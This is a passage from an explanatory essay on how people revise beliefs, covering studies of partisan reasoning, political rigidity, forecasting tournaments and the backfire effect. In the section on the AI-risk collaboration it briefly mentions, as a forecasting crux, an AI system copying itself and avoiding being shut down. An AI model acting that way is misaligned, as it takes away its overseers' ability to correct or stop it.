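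A left-leaning participant probably wants to hear that people who accept climate change are open-minded. She probably also believed it already, because of the people she knows and the news she reads. Telling her the opposite goes against both her loyalties and her earlier beliefs, so we can't tell from her reaction which of them mattered.

Tappin and his colleagues also object to relying on people's ratings of evidence. They describe a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who gave people an article linking heavy coffee drinking by women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research as less convincing than men and other women did. Their ratings alone would have made them look closed-minded, but they also became considerably more inclined to think they might get the disease.

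To avoid both problems, Tappin and his colleagues measured beliefs directly and compared them with a Bayesian benchmark. They asked 501 online workers how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half favoured Democrats, such as the claim that wages had risen in President Obama's last four years, and half favoured Republicans, such as the claim that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each answer, participants saw TRUE or FALSE, a message they knew was correct two times out of three. They later rated all the statements again.

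A TRUE message is twice as probable for a true statement (2/3) as for a false one (1/3), so its likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who was 60% sure a statement was true before seeing TRUE should multiply her odds of 1.5 to 1 by 2, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. If she says 80%, she has overshot by 5 points. This calculation includes her earlier belief about each statement, so nobody can mistake that belief for party loyalty.

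People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to end closer to the benchmark. The correlation between their scores and their average distance from it was −0.20 (Kendall's tau). Leaving ties aside, this means that in a random pair of participants, the one with the higher score will be closer to the benchmark about 60% of the time. When the researchers measured distance as a ratio instead of a difference, the correlation was only −0.06 and not statistically significant.

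Compared with low scorers, high scorers moved further after messages that suited their party and less far after messages that didn't. This happened because low scorers tended to move too far after unwelcome messages and not far enough after welcome ones, and high scorers made less of this mistake. Suppose the right response to every message is a shift of 10 points. If low scorers move 8 points after welcome messages and 12 after unwelcome ones, and high scorers move 10 after both, high scorers look more partisan by comparison even though they respond correctly. Without a benchmark for the right response, the researchers could have concluded that high scorers were more partisan, as Kahan's theory predicts.

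People asked the same question twice give slightly different answers, which could have produced these results. The team therefore repeated the study without showing the messages, and the link between test scores and distance from the benchmark disappeared. They then ran another version with 1,004 people, who knew only that the messages were right more often than not. Each participant estimated how reliable the messages were, and the researchers used that estimate to calculate the person's benchmark. People generally changed their answers less than their own estimates required, as McDiarmid's psychologists did, but high scorers again came closer to the benchmark. The correlation between test scores and distance from it was −0.18.

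The advantage was small, and the evidence was unusual. A one-word message contains no methods to criticise or findings to reinterpret, so skilled reasoners had little chance to argue against it. The statements were partisan but avoided deeply entrenched disputes like gun control or abortion, where Tappin and his colleagues think a bias among skilled people is more likely to appear. An earlier experiment by Taber and Lodge did use such issues, and the people who knew most about politics tended to hold more extreme opinions after reading arguments on both sides. But that experiment had no benchmark, so it can't show whether their shift was a mistake.

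Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, covered a wider range of issues by asking two samples of about 1,000 Americans each for their views on 17 scientific claims that a separate group had judged politically divisive. Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers on most of these claims. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the scientific view, and there were only weak signs that reasoning skill pushed the parties apart. Knowledge of basic scientific facts was the most consistent predictor of people's views. In two further experiments, the researchers asked people to judge arguments about climate change in a partisan way, and better reasoners became, if anything, less polarised.

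Kahan's theory may therefore describe a few issues, such as climate change, that researchers chose to study because they are unusually divisive. Even on those issues, the surveys do not show that biased interpretation of the same evidence led skilled people in the two parties to disagree more. They may have seen different evidence, since people who follow the news closely also hear more of their own side's arguments.

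### Are conservatives, liberals or extremists more rigid?

If skill explains little, some political outlooks may make people less willing to follow the evidence. The idea dates from at least 1950, when Theodor Adorno and his co-authors described an authoritarian personality that they associated with the right. Researchers have since reported, mostly from questionnaires, that conservatives are on average more dogmatic and less tolerant of uncertainty than liberals. Others argue that loyalty to a group makes people resist unwelcome facts whatever their politics, so liberals and conservatives are about equally biased but on different subjects. A third group thinks extremists on both sides are the most rigid, because an extreme ideology offers simple and certain answers. In one line of research, people with extreme politics were less sensitive to evidence that arrived after they had made a choice,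 even in visual tasks unrelated to politics.

Supporters of all three views designed the research by Bowes and colleagues, in which people rated political statements before and after reading evidence for them. A colleague who had not taken a side in print analyzed the data. The statements came in pairs, and each participant saw only one from each pair. In one pair, one statement said that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the other said that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in total, and in the second they recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

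| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Average shift among liberals (points out of 100) | 20.4 | 14.7 |
| Average shift among conservatives | 17.7 | 12.8 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Liberals moved slightly further towards the evidence than conservatives in both studies. With a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, a randomly chosen liberal would move further than a randomly chosen conservative about 53% of the time. Bowes and colleagues give a gap of 0.05 for the two studies together, which is smaller than in either study alone. This is probably because about three-quarters of the liberals took part in the second study, where the evidence moved everyone less, against about half of the conservatives. Pooling the scores therefore lowers the liberals' average more.

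Bowes and colleagues also estimated how the shift varied along a political scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). Someone at 100 would move about 5 points less than someone at 0 in the first study, and about 2 points less in the second. Economic conservatism had weaker effects than social conservatism. When the researchers measured conservatism by people's attitudes to specific issues, such as abortion, instead of the labels they gave themselves, the link with rigidity disappeared.

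Extremism had a slightly larger effect. On average, people moved about 0.07 points less for each step they were from the middle of the scale, so someone at either end, 50 steps away, would move about 3.5 points less than someone in the middle. Extreme conservatives were often more rigid than extreme liberals, though not on every measure.

The rivals agreed on these numbers but not on what they mean. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that every significant difference between left and right went in the direction they expected, in a study designed to be fair to both sides. Those who think the two sides are alike can reply that the differences are too close to zero to matter in practice. The team had decided not to set in advance how large a difference would have to be to count, so the results could not settle the dispute. They did agree that moderates were the least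 rigid, and that psychologists should focus less on which group is more rigid and more on which situations make people rigid.

### Evidence from Poland

The pattern on the right and left may depend on the country. In *Facts Won't Save Us*, Kossowska and Knorr (2026) describe experiments in Poland, including one that Kossowska and colleagues published in 2025. People from across the political spectrum read strong arguments against their own positions on issues such as abortion and immigration, and on non-political subjects. They then said how strongly they still held those positions. A comparison group spent the same amount of time on an unrelated task, and their views barely changed.

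People near the political centre changed their views the most and people at both ends changed theirs less, which fits the American results on extremism. But in Poland, right-wing participants were slightly more likely to revise their views than left-wing ones. Kossowska and Knorr suggest that the Catholic Church and right-wing governments have made conservative beliefs feel secure there, so people who hold them have less need to defend them. Liberal ideas are more dominant in the countries where most of the earlier findings come from, which might make conservatives there feel threatened. This explanation is plausible, but Kossowska and Knorr proposed it after seeing the result. To test it, researchers would have to measure how secure people feel and check whether that predicts who changes their mind.

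The American and Polish experiments also tested different things. Bowes and colleagues gave people evidence for a factual claim, which might or might not suit them. The Polish participants always read arguments against their own positions, many of which were moral. Someone can understand every argument against abortion and still support it without getting a fact wrong.

Neither team could calculate how far people should have moved, which matters especially for extremists. People with extreme views tend to be surer of them, so they should often move by fewer points. Suppose a moderate is 60% confident of a claim and an extremist is 95% confident, and both read evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is false. The moderate should drop by 33 points and the extremist by only 12, but a researcher comparing only the shifts would call the extremist rigid. The extremist may have been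 too sure to begin with, but that would be a fault in how she formed the belief, not in how she responded to this evidence.

*Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* reports, however, that people in the United States and the Netherlands with extreme opinions tended to become more moderate when the same people were surveyed over several years. Part of such a change can be an illusion, because people's answers vary a little from one survey to the next. Someone who happens to tick the most extreme box one year will, on average, tick a less extreme one later. If random variation alone limited the correlation between two years' answers to 0.7, people who were two standard deviations from the average in the first year would be about 1.4 away in the second, even though nobody had changed their mind. People at the end of a scale can also move in only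 one direction. Still, people who are slow to respond to a single article may change their minds over several years.

### How much depends on the subject

In an earlier experiment in Poland, people with strong left-wing and strong right-wing views did not differ in how much they revised their beliefs. Both groups revised their political beliefs less than their non-political ones. The preprint *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* likewise reports that people updated their beliefs nearly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but did worse when the content was politically charged.

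One possible reason is that people treat political opinions as part of who they are. *Neural correlates of belief change in political and non-political domains* (2026) reports brain scans of 43 people with firm left-wing views, taken while they read arguments against their beliefs. Kossowska and Knorr report that political arguments produced more activity in areas associated with thinking about oneself, and that participants with the most activity in one of these areas were least likely to change their minds. This supports the idea only weakly, because the same areas are active in many kinds of thinking and a sample of 43 is too small to measure differences between individuals precisely.

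The effect of education also varies between countries. Kossowska and Knorr describe a study of 64 countries in which better-educated people in poorer and middle-income countries were more likely to believe in climate change, whatever their politics. In highly developed countries, education had less effect on right-wing people, and sometimes the opposite effect. Reasoning skill could similarly lead people to agree in some countries but not in others, depending on whether the local parties had taken sides on the issue.

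Even open-minded thinking does not have the same relationship with politics everywhere. In one of Kossowska's studies, right-wing people who scored high on it held much more accurate beliefs than other right-wing people, including about facts that clashed with their ideology, while it made little difference on the left. Pennycook and Cheyne's American surveys found nearly the reverse, with open-minded thinking predicting acceptance of science much better among Democrats than among Republicans. The two teams used different questions about different facts, so nationality may not fully explain the contrast. Still, a finding about which side benefits from open-mindedness in one country is a poor guide to other countries.

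## What do good forecasters show about changing one's mind?

Most of the experiments on political beliefs could measure how much people changed their minds, but not how much they should have. Forecasting partly solves this problem. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event, revises the estimate as news arrives, and eventually finds out what happened. Researchers can then compare dozens of revisions per person with the outcomes.

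### Scoring a forecast

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

2 × (1 − probability given to what actually happened)²

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary forecaster who estimates the chance that Bashar al-Assad will stop being president of Syria by 1 May 2020. She starts at 25%, later confirms that estimate, raises it to 45% and ends at 9%. Assad was still president then, so she had given the right answer 75%, then 55%, then 91%. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2 and 50% always scores 0.5, her estimates score 0.125, 0.405 and 0.016. Tournaments average the score over the days a question is open, so if each estimate stood for a third of the time, her overall score would be 0.18.

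The score rewards honesty. If she believes the probability is 25%, she can expect a score of 0.375 by saying so, and a worse 0.42 by saying 10% to look decisive. But the score can't show whether 45% was a mistake when she gave it, since Assad's position may really have weakened that month. Nobody knows the correct probability of a single event, so skill can only be judged over many questions.

### Open-minded people look for more information

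Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, tested whether people who score higher on a questionnaire measuring actively open-minded thinking (AOT) make more accurate estimates. In their first study, 183 online workers saw a jumble of objects for four seconds and had to say which type was most common. They could look again as often as they liked, and looked between five and six times on average. People with higher AOT scores looked more often (a correlation of about 0.25) and were right more often (about 0.18). Need for cognition and grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) did not predict accuracy.

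In the second study, 220 people did the same tasks, but the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight. AOT no longer predicted accuracy. Open-minded people had apparently done better because they gathered more information, and were no better at using a given amount. These results don't show how they handle unwelcome evidence because, as Haran and colleagues point out, nobody had an opinion about the objects beforehand.

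The third study asked 200 people to predict the winners of ten American football games from a past season. Before each prediction, they could request up to ten facts about the teams, such as their records and injuries. High AOT scorers again requested more facts. They also made more correct predictions in the six games that the team with the better record won. In the other four, the underdog won and the facts were misleading. People who had requested more facts did worse in those games, and AOT gave no advantage. Someone who follows the evidence will sometimes be wrong because of it, and a researcher who scored only those four games would have concluded that people predict better when they know less.

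### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. The Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited volunteers through blogs, mailing lists and press coverage, and required them to have a bachelor's degree or be about to get one. The volunteers could revise their forecasts at any time, and saw their scores and rankings. They received gift certificates for taking part, but no money for accuracy.

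*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes the project's best forecasters as better at spotting patterns, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics than the rest. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. The project had given most of them advantages, such as training or a good team, so their success was not due to character alone.

Atanasov and colleagues looked more closely at updating in a study of 515 people who had worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten of 481 questions. On average, these people made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed a forecast by 20 percentage points when they revised it. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run could not create a link between habits and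 accuracy. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for someone without training (lower is better). With average habits, that person would score 0.36.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 0.39 (1.1 forecasts) | 0.33 (2.8 forecasts) |
| Size of each change | 0.33 (10 points) | 0.39 (31 points) |
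| Share of entries that repeat the last forecast | 0.35 (1%) | 0.37 (37%) |

Forecasters who made frequent, small changes were the most accurate. Each habit matters only modestly on its own. A score of 0.33 is equivalent to always giving 59% to the right answer, and 0.39 is equivalent to giving it 56% (lower scores are better). The difference was larger when the habits were combined. People who were above the median in frequency and below it in size scored 0.29, equivalent to 62%, while people with the opposite pattern scored 0.43, equivalent to 54%.

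Forecasters who changed their minds in small steps had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who updated often started no better than anyone else but finished better. When forecasters in the first group, and perhaps the researchers in Vivalt and Coville's experiment, shifted only a little, it tended to be because they were already nearly right, not because they were stubborn.

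Telling people to make smaller changes would not help them, however. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if everybody had moved 30% less, the scores got up to 4% worse. Moving 20% to 30% further improved the scores by only 0.3%, and about two-thirds of the forecasters would have scored better with larger changes. So the forecasters underreacted a little, though much less than McDiarmid's psychologists did. In a different check, forecasters moved back and forth too much while a question was open, except for those who made small changes. Both results may be true, because the recalculation covered only the last forecast on each question, and someone can waver for weeks and still end with a forecast that has moved too little.

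### Trait, training, practice or selection?

Forecasters' updating habits are very stable. The size of a forecaster's changes correlated at 0.79 between one half of the questions and the other, and their frequency at 0.98. This is compatible with the finding by Bowes and colleagues that only a quarter of the variation in belief shifts comes from stable differences between people, because they were describing single shifts. A tendency that is hard to see in one experiment can be obvious after a year of forecasting. If a quarter of the variation in each shift is stable, the averages of two sets of 21 shifts, about what a typical forecaster supplied, should correlate at nearly 0.9.

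Forecasters with more political knowledge or higher scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) tended to update more often. Those with higher fluid intelligence tended to make smaller changes, and fluid intelligence was the only one of the three traits that still predicted accuracy after controlling for updating habits and training. These controls could hide a benefit of open-mindedness, because if open-minded people forecast better by updating more often, controlling for frequency removes that advantage.

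The evidence on training is stronger, because the project assigned it at random. About half of the participants took a one-hour course on finding out how often similar events had happened before, averaging several sources, and revising forecasts. It made them 8% to 10% more accurate in each of the four seasons. In the sample of 515, trained people made 12% smaller changes and forecast about 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be chance. The course did not tell people to make small changes. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller changes account for 29% of its effect on accuracy, but the size of the changes was not randomised. Their sample also excluded people who rarely updated, and if training affected who was excluded, the trained and untrained groups were not strictly comparable.

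An hour of instruction made about as much difference to forecasting accuracy as 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, and far more than any measured difference in actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Here too, a specific procedure helped more than an open-minded attitude.

The effect of practice is harder to judge. Frequent updaters logged in more often and clicked on more news links, and the best forecasters regarded forecasting as a skill that takes sustained effort. But participants chose how much to do, and those who attempted more questions were not more accurate on average. Participants may have learned from their scores and rankings, but the tournament had no comparison group that forecast without feedback.

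The project's "superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, owe much of their fame to selection. The 175 of them worked in teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. The project had chosen them for accuracy, grouped them with other good forecasters and given them a title to live up to, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed to their results. Luck also helped some of them qualify, since accuracy on one half of the questions correlated at only 0.75 with accuracy on the other.

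The project shows that some people revise their beliefs often and well. It did not compare groups by self-image or occupation, so it does not show whether these are the people who call themselves rational. Its questions also gave the mostly American volunteers little reason to resist the evidence. Atanasov and colleagues note that a change of leader in Zimbabwe arouses less passion among these volunteers than an American political dispute.

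### A question that nobody could score

In 2022 Tetlock and others gave superforecasters a harder test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, ran it from June to October with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Participants estimated the chance that various disasters would strike by 2100, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

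The biggest disagreement was about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

They suggest that without the prospect of embarrassing feedback, people looked for arguments that confirmed what they already thought. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between the short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, though, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for the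 next two years.

The format may also have contributed. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several of whom had taken part, complained of slow written exchanges and hastily written notes, and one suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert group also drew heavily on effective altruism, where worry about human extinction is common. Among the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI before, and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them.

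### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, the method Kahneman promoted for scientific disputes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with the subject. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

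Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks they spoke to an opponent by video, summarised that person's view and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
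| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and regulators had begun to take notice. Those three were responding more to the news than to their opponents' arguments.

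Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of movement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because each side could summarise the other's case much as its supporters did.

They also found that different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. Participants proposed about 250 cruxes. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI systems, such as METR, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

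This is partly because a rational person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If they thought they would probably raise it a lot, they should have raised it already. So even a sceptic who is open to evidence will usually see nothing that moves them much.

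The gap narrowed when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

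Finally, the two groups differed in what they trusted. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. In Bayesian terms, the groups assigned different likelihood ratios to whole classes of evidence, so a single fact was unlikely to settle their disagreement.

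The collaboration had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and no comparison group that followed the news without arguing. The sceptics' tiny probabilities are also hard to interpret. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Skilled forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but a move from 0.10% to 0.12% may be just noise.

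### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
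| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

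AI continued to progress faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company heads had been slightly too optimistic. His own predictions were also too slow. Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. In a survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%, though forecasts for a cybersecurity test were 20 points too low.

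Forecasters have since revised their views. In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact on society would be in 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7 and the rise of the human species ranks 10. When it repeated the question nine months later, both groups expected a larger impact (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). After a run of underestimates, they were right to revise upward, but without a Bayesian benchmark nobody can tell whether they revised far enough.

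### From short questions to long ones

In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so we can't use short-run accuracy to decide whom to believe about 2100.

The AI results do favour the experts on one point, the speed of progress. The experts had given the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 in favour of their view. The other three ratios were between 2 and 3.5. The ratios shouldn't be multiplied together as if they were independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that progress in general was faster.

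The expected speed of AI progress accounts for little of the disagreement about extinction, however. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Assuming that only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's final median by its figure gives a rough chance of catastrophe, once that AI exists, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Test scores provide almost no evidence about that difference, except that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

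Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose the concerned group's original 25% were spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100. The probability of three years without a catastrophe would then be about 99% on their view and almost 100% on the sceptics'. The likelihood ratio is about 0.99, so those three years should hardly change anyone's mind. The evidence is even weaker if the danger lies mostly in the later years.

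The accuracy of existential risk forecasts cannot be checked for decades, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) proposed scoring people on how well they predict other people's judgments. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' judgments gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better informed, or they may only have known what most people thought.

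The evidence on forecasting skill comes mostly from questions that resolve in less than two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Tetlock in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, but that researchers don't yet know how this skill declines on other kinds. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

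## How far can evidence move people on contested questions?

Forecasters usually find out whether they were right, but it is harder to settle whether the death penalty deters murder or whether gun laws save lives. For decades many psychologists believed that evidence on such questions changed few minds and could even push people further apart.

### The case for pessimism

Much of that belief goes back to the capital punishment experiment, in which each side preferred the studies that agreed with it. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and invited back 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. For each study, students first read the result on a card,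 then a longer account of the methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies.

The students showed biased assimilation, accepting evidence that fitted their view and finding fault with evidence that didn't. Rating how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found a deterrent effect 1.5 and the one that didn't −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become more hostile. Lord and colleagues warned that social science would "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

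In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to correct. They gave people mock news articles containing a misleading claim, sometimes followed by a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that American forces had found them.

The best-known story of belief surviving disproof comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers beforehand. By the book's account, when neither came, her followers concluded that the light they had spread had saved the world, and began recruiting with new energy. The book helped launch the theory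 of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes most of this after reading the researchers' newly unsealed notes. Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. She and her followers had also been recruiting for months before the flood was due. In the spring of 1954 she said aliens had told her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead published letters about the flood in a magazine that autumn. The researchers also influenced the group. Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", openly doubted Martin after the saucers failed to appear, then returned to the house and declared that his faith was restored. Only then did Martin write the message explaining why there would be no flood.

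Kelly's weaker evidence includes several recruiting episodes he quotes from 18 and 19 December. By then newspapers had taken up the story and one promised rescue had failed to happen, so Festinger and his colleagues could count these episodes as responses to disappointment. The messages and letters from earlier in the year don't have that problem. Later observers of other groups also mostly failed to find the pattern. A Baha'i group, for example, lost members and enthusiasm after a prediction of the apocalypse failed.

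### What the classic experiment left out

The 1979 data already contained a sign that the evidence was affecting the students' views. The table shows how far they said their support for the death penalty had moved, on the same scale from −8 to 8.

| After reading | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result of the study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Only the result of the study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
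| The full account of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| The full account of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both sides moved toward the position a result supported when they saw only that result. They moved apart only after reading the critics' objections and writing an essay on each study.

The students were also judging their own change, and someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may feel surer without having changed their opinion. Later researchers who compared people's opinions before and after reading mixed evidence generally did not find that the two sides had moved further apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, from 1996, concluded that true polarisation happens but is infrequent. Some apparent polarisation comes from people with no opinion forming a moderate one.

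The larger flaw was that everybody read the same pair of studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed this with nearly the same materials. They recruited 683 people online with clear views on the death penalty and randomly assigned each to read two reports. Some read two reports that executions reduce crime, some read two that executions increase it, and others read inconclusive reports or a mixture.

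In the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock analysed the 118 people who had read the original combination of one study on each side. Using the same analysis as Lord and colleagues, they closely replicated the 1979 result. Supporters said they had become 2.6 points more favourable, and opponents said they had become 3.1 points less favourable.

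Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a different answer. The next table shows how much higher people rated two statements, on seven-point scales, after reading two favourable reports than after reading two unfavourable ones.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| "The death penalty reduces crime" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "I am in favour of the death penalty" | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both sides moved towards the evidence, and they moved by the same amount on the factual question. They could do this even while rating the unwelcome study as poor.

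Guess and Coppock found no backlash in two other experiments either. In one, people on both sides watched videos for or against a higher minimum wage, and the wage they favored moved in the direction the videos argued for. The other experiment, on gun control, hardly moved anyone, perhaps because the researchers ran it shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, when the national argument was at its height. Of the 24 effects they estimated across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant.

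These are averages, and an average can hide a minority who react against the evidence. If 80% of people moved 10 points towards a claim and 20% moved 10 points away, the average would be a 6-point move towards it. Guess and Coppock point out that such a backlash should make people's opinions more spread out. They found no reliable sign of this for guns or the death penalty. Opinions on the minimum wage did spread out in some groups, but that could equally mean that some people moved further than others in the same direction.

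### The backfire effect mostly disappears

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, also political scientists, tested for backfire in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely, and found none. Guess and Coppock describe an apparently earlier count of Wood and Porter's results, with one backfire in 36 tests. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Wood and Porter added that people were especially glad to accept a correction that embarrassed the other side. But people across the political spectrum usually moved at least part of the way towards the correction.

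However, in an experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, correcting myths about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler later found this again. The intention to vaccinate depends on more than belief in the myth, though.

Nyhan and Reifler are also a good example of scientists revising their own claim. They later worked with Wood and Porter on experiments about Donald Trump's statements in the 2016 campaign. Corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but left their opinion of him about the same. Nyhan has since argued that the backfire effect does not explain why false beliefs last.

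### Strong evidence and mixed evidence

Stephanie Anglin, a psychologist at Hobart and William Smith Colleges, asked whether earlier researchers had given people any reason to change their minds. She said she probably would not change her own beliefs after reading two studies with opposite findings (Hobart and William Smith Colleges, *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can*, 2025).

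Bayes' rule supports her. If a study finding deterrence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an equally good study finding none has a ratio of 1/4, then

4 × 1/4 = 1

and the pair should leave everybody exactly where they started. An experiment built this way can catch people moving when they shouldn't, but it can't show whether they would move when they should.

In work published in 2019, Anglin gave people findings that all pointed the same way, and their views shifted to match. The result surprised her enough that she checked her data for coding errors. She and three former students later repeated the work with questions about capital punishment, gun control and whether video games cause aggression. Strong evidence again shifted people's views, and in many cases the shift was still there the next day. The college's account gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the shifts were or whether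 they were as large as the evidence justified.

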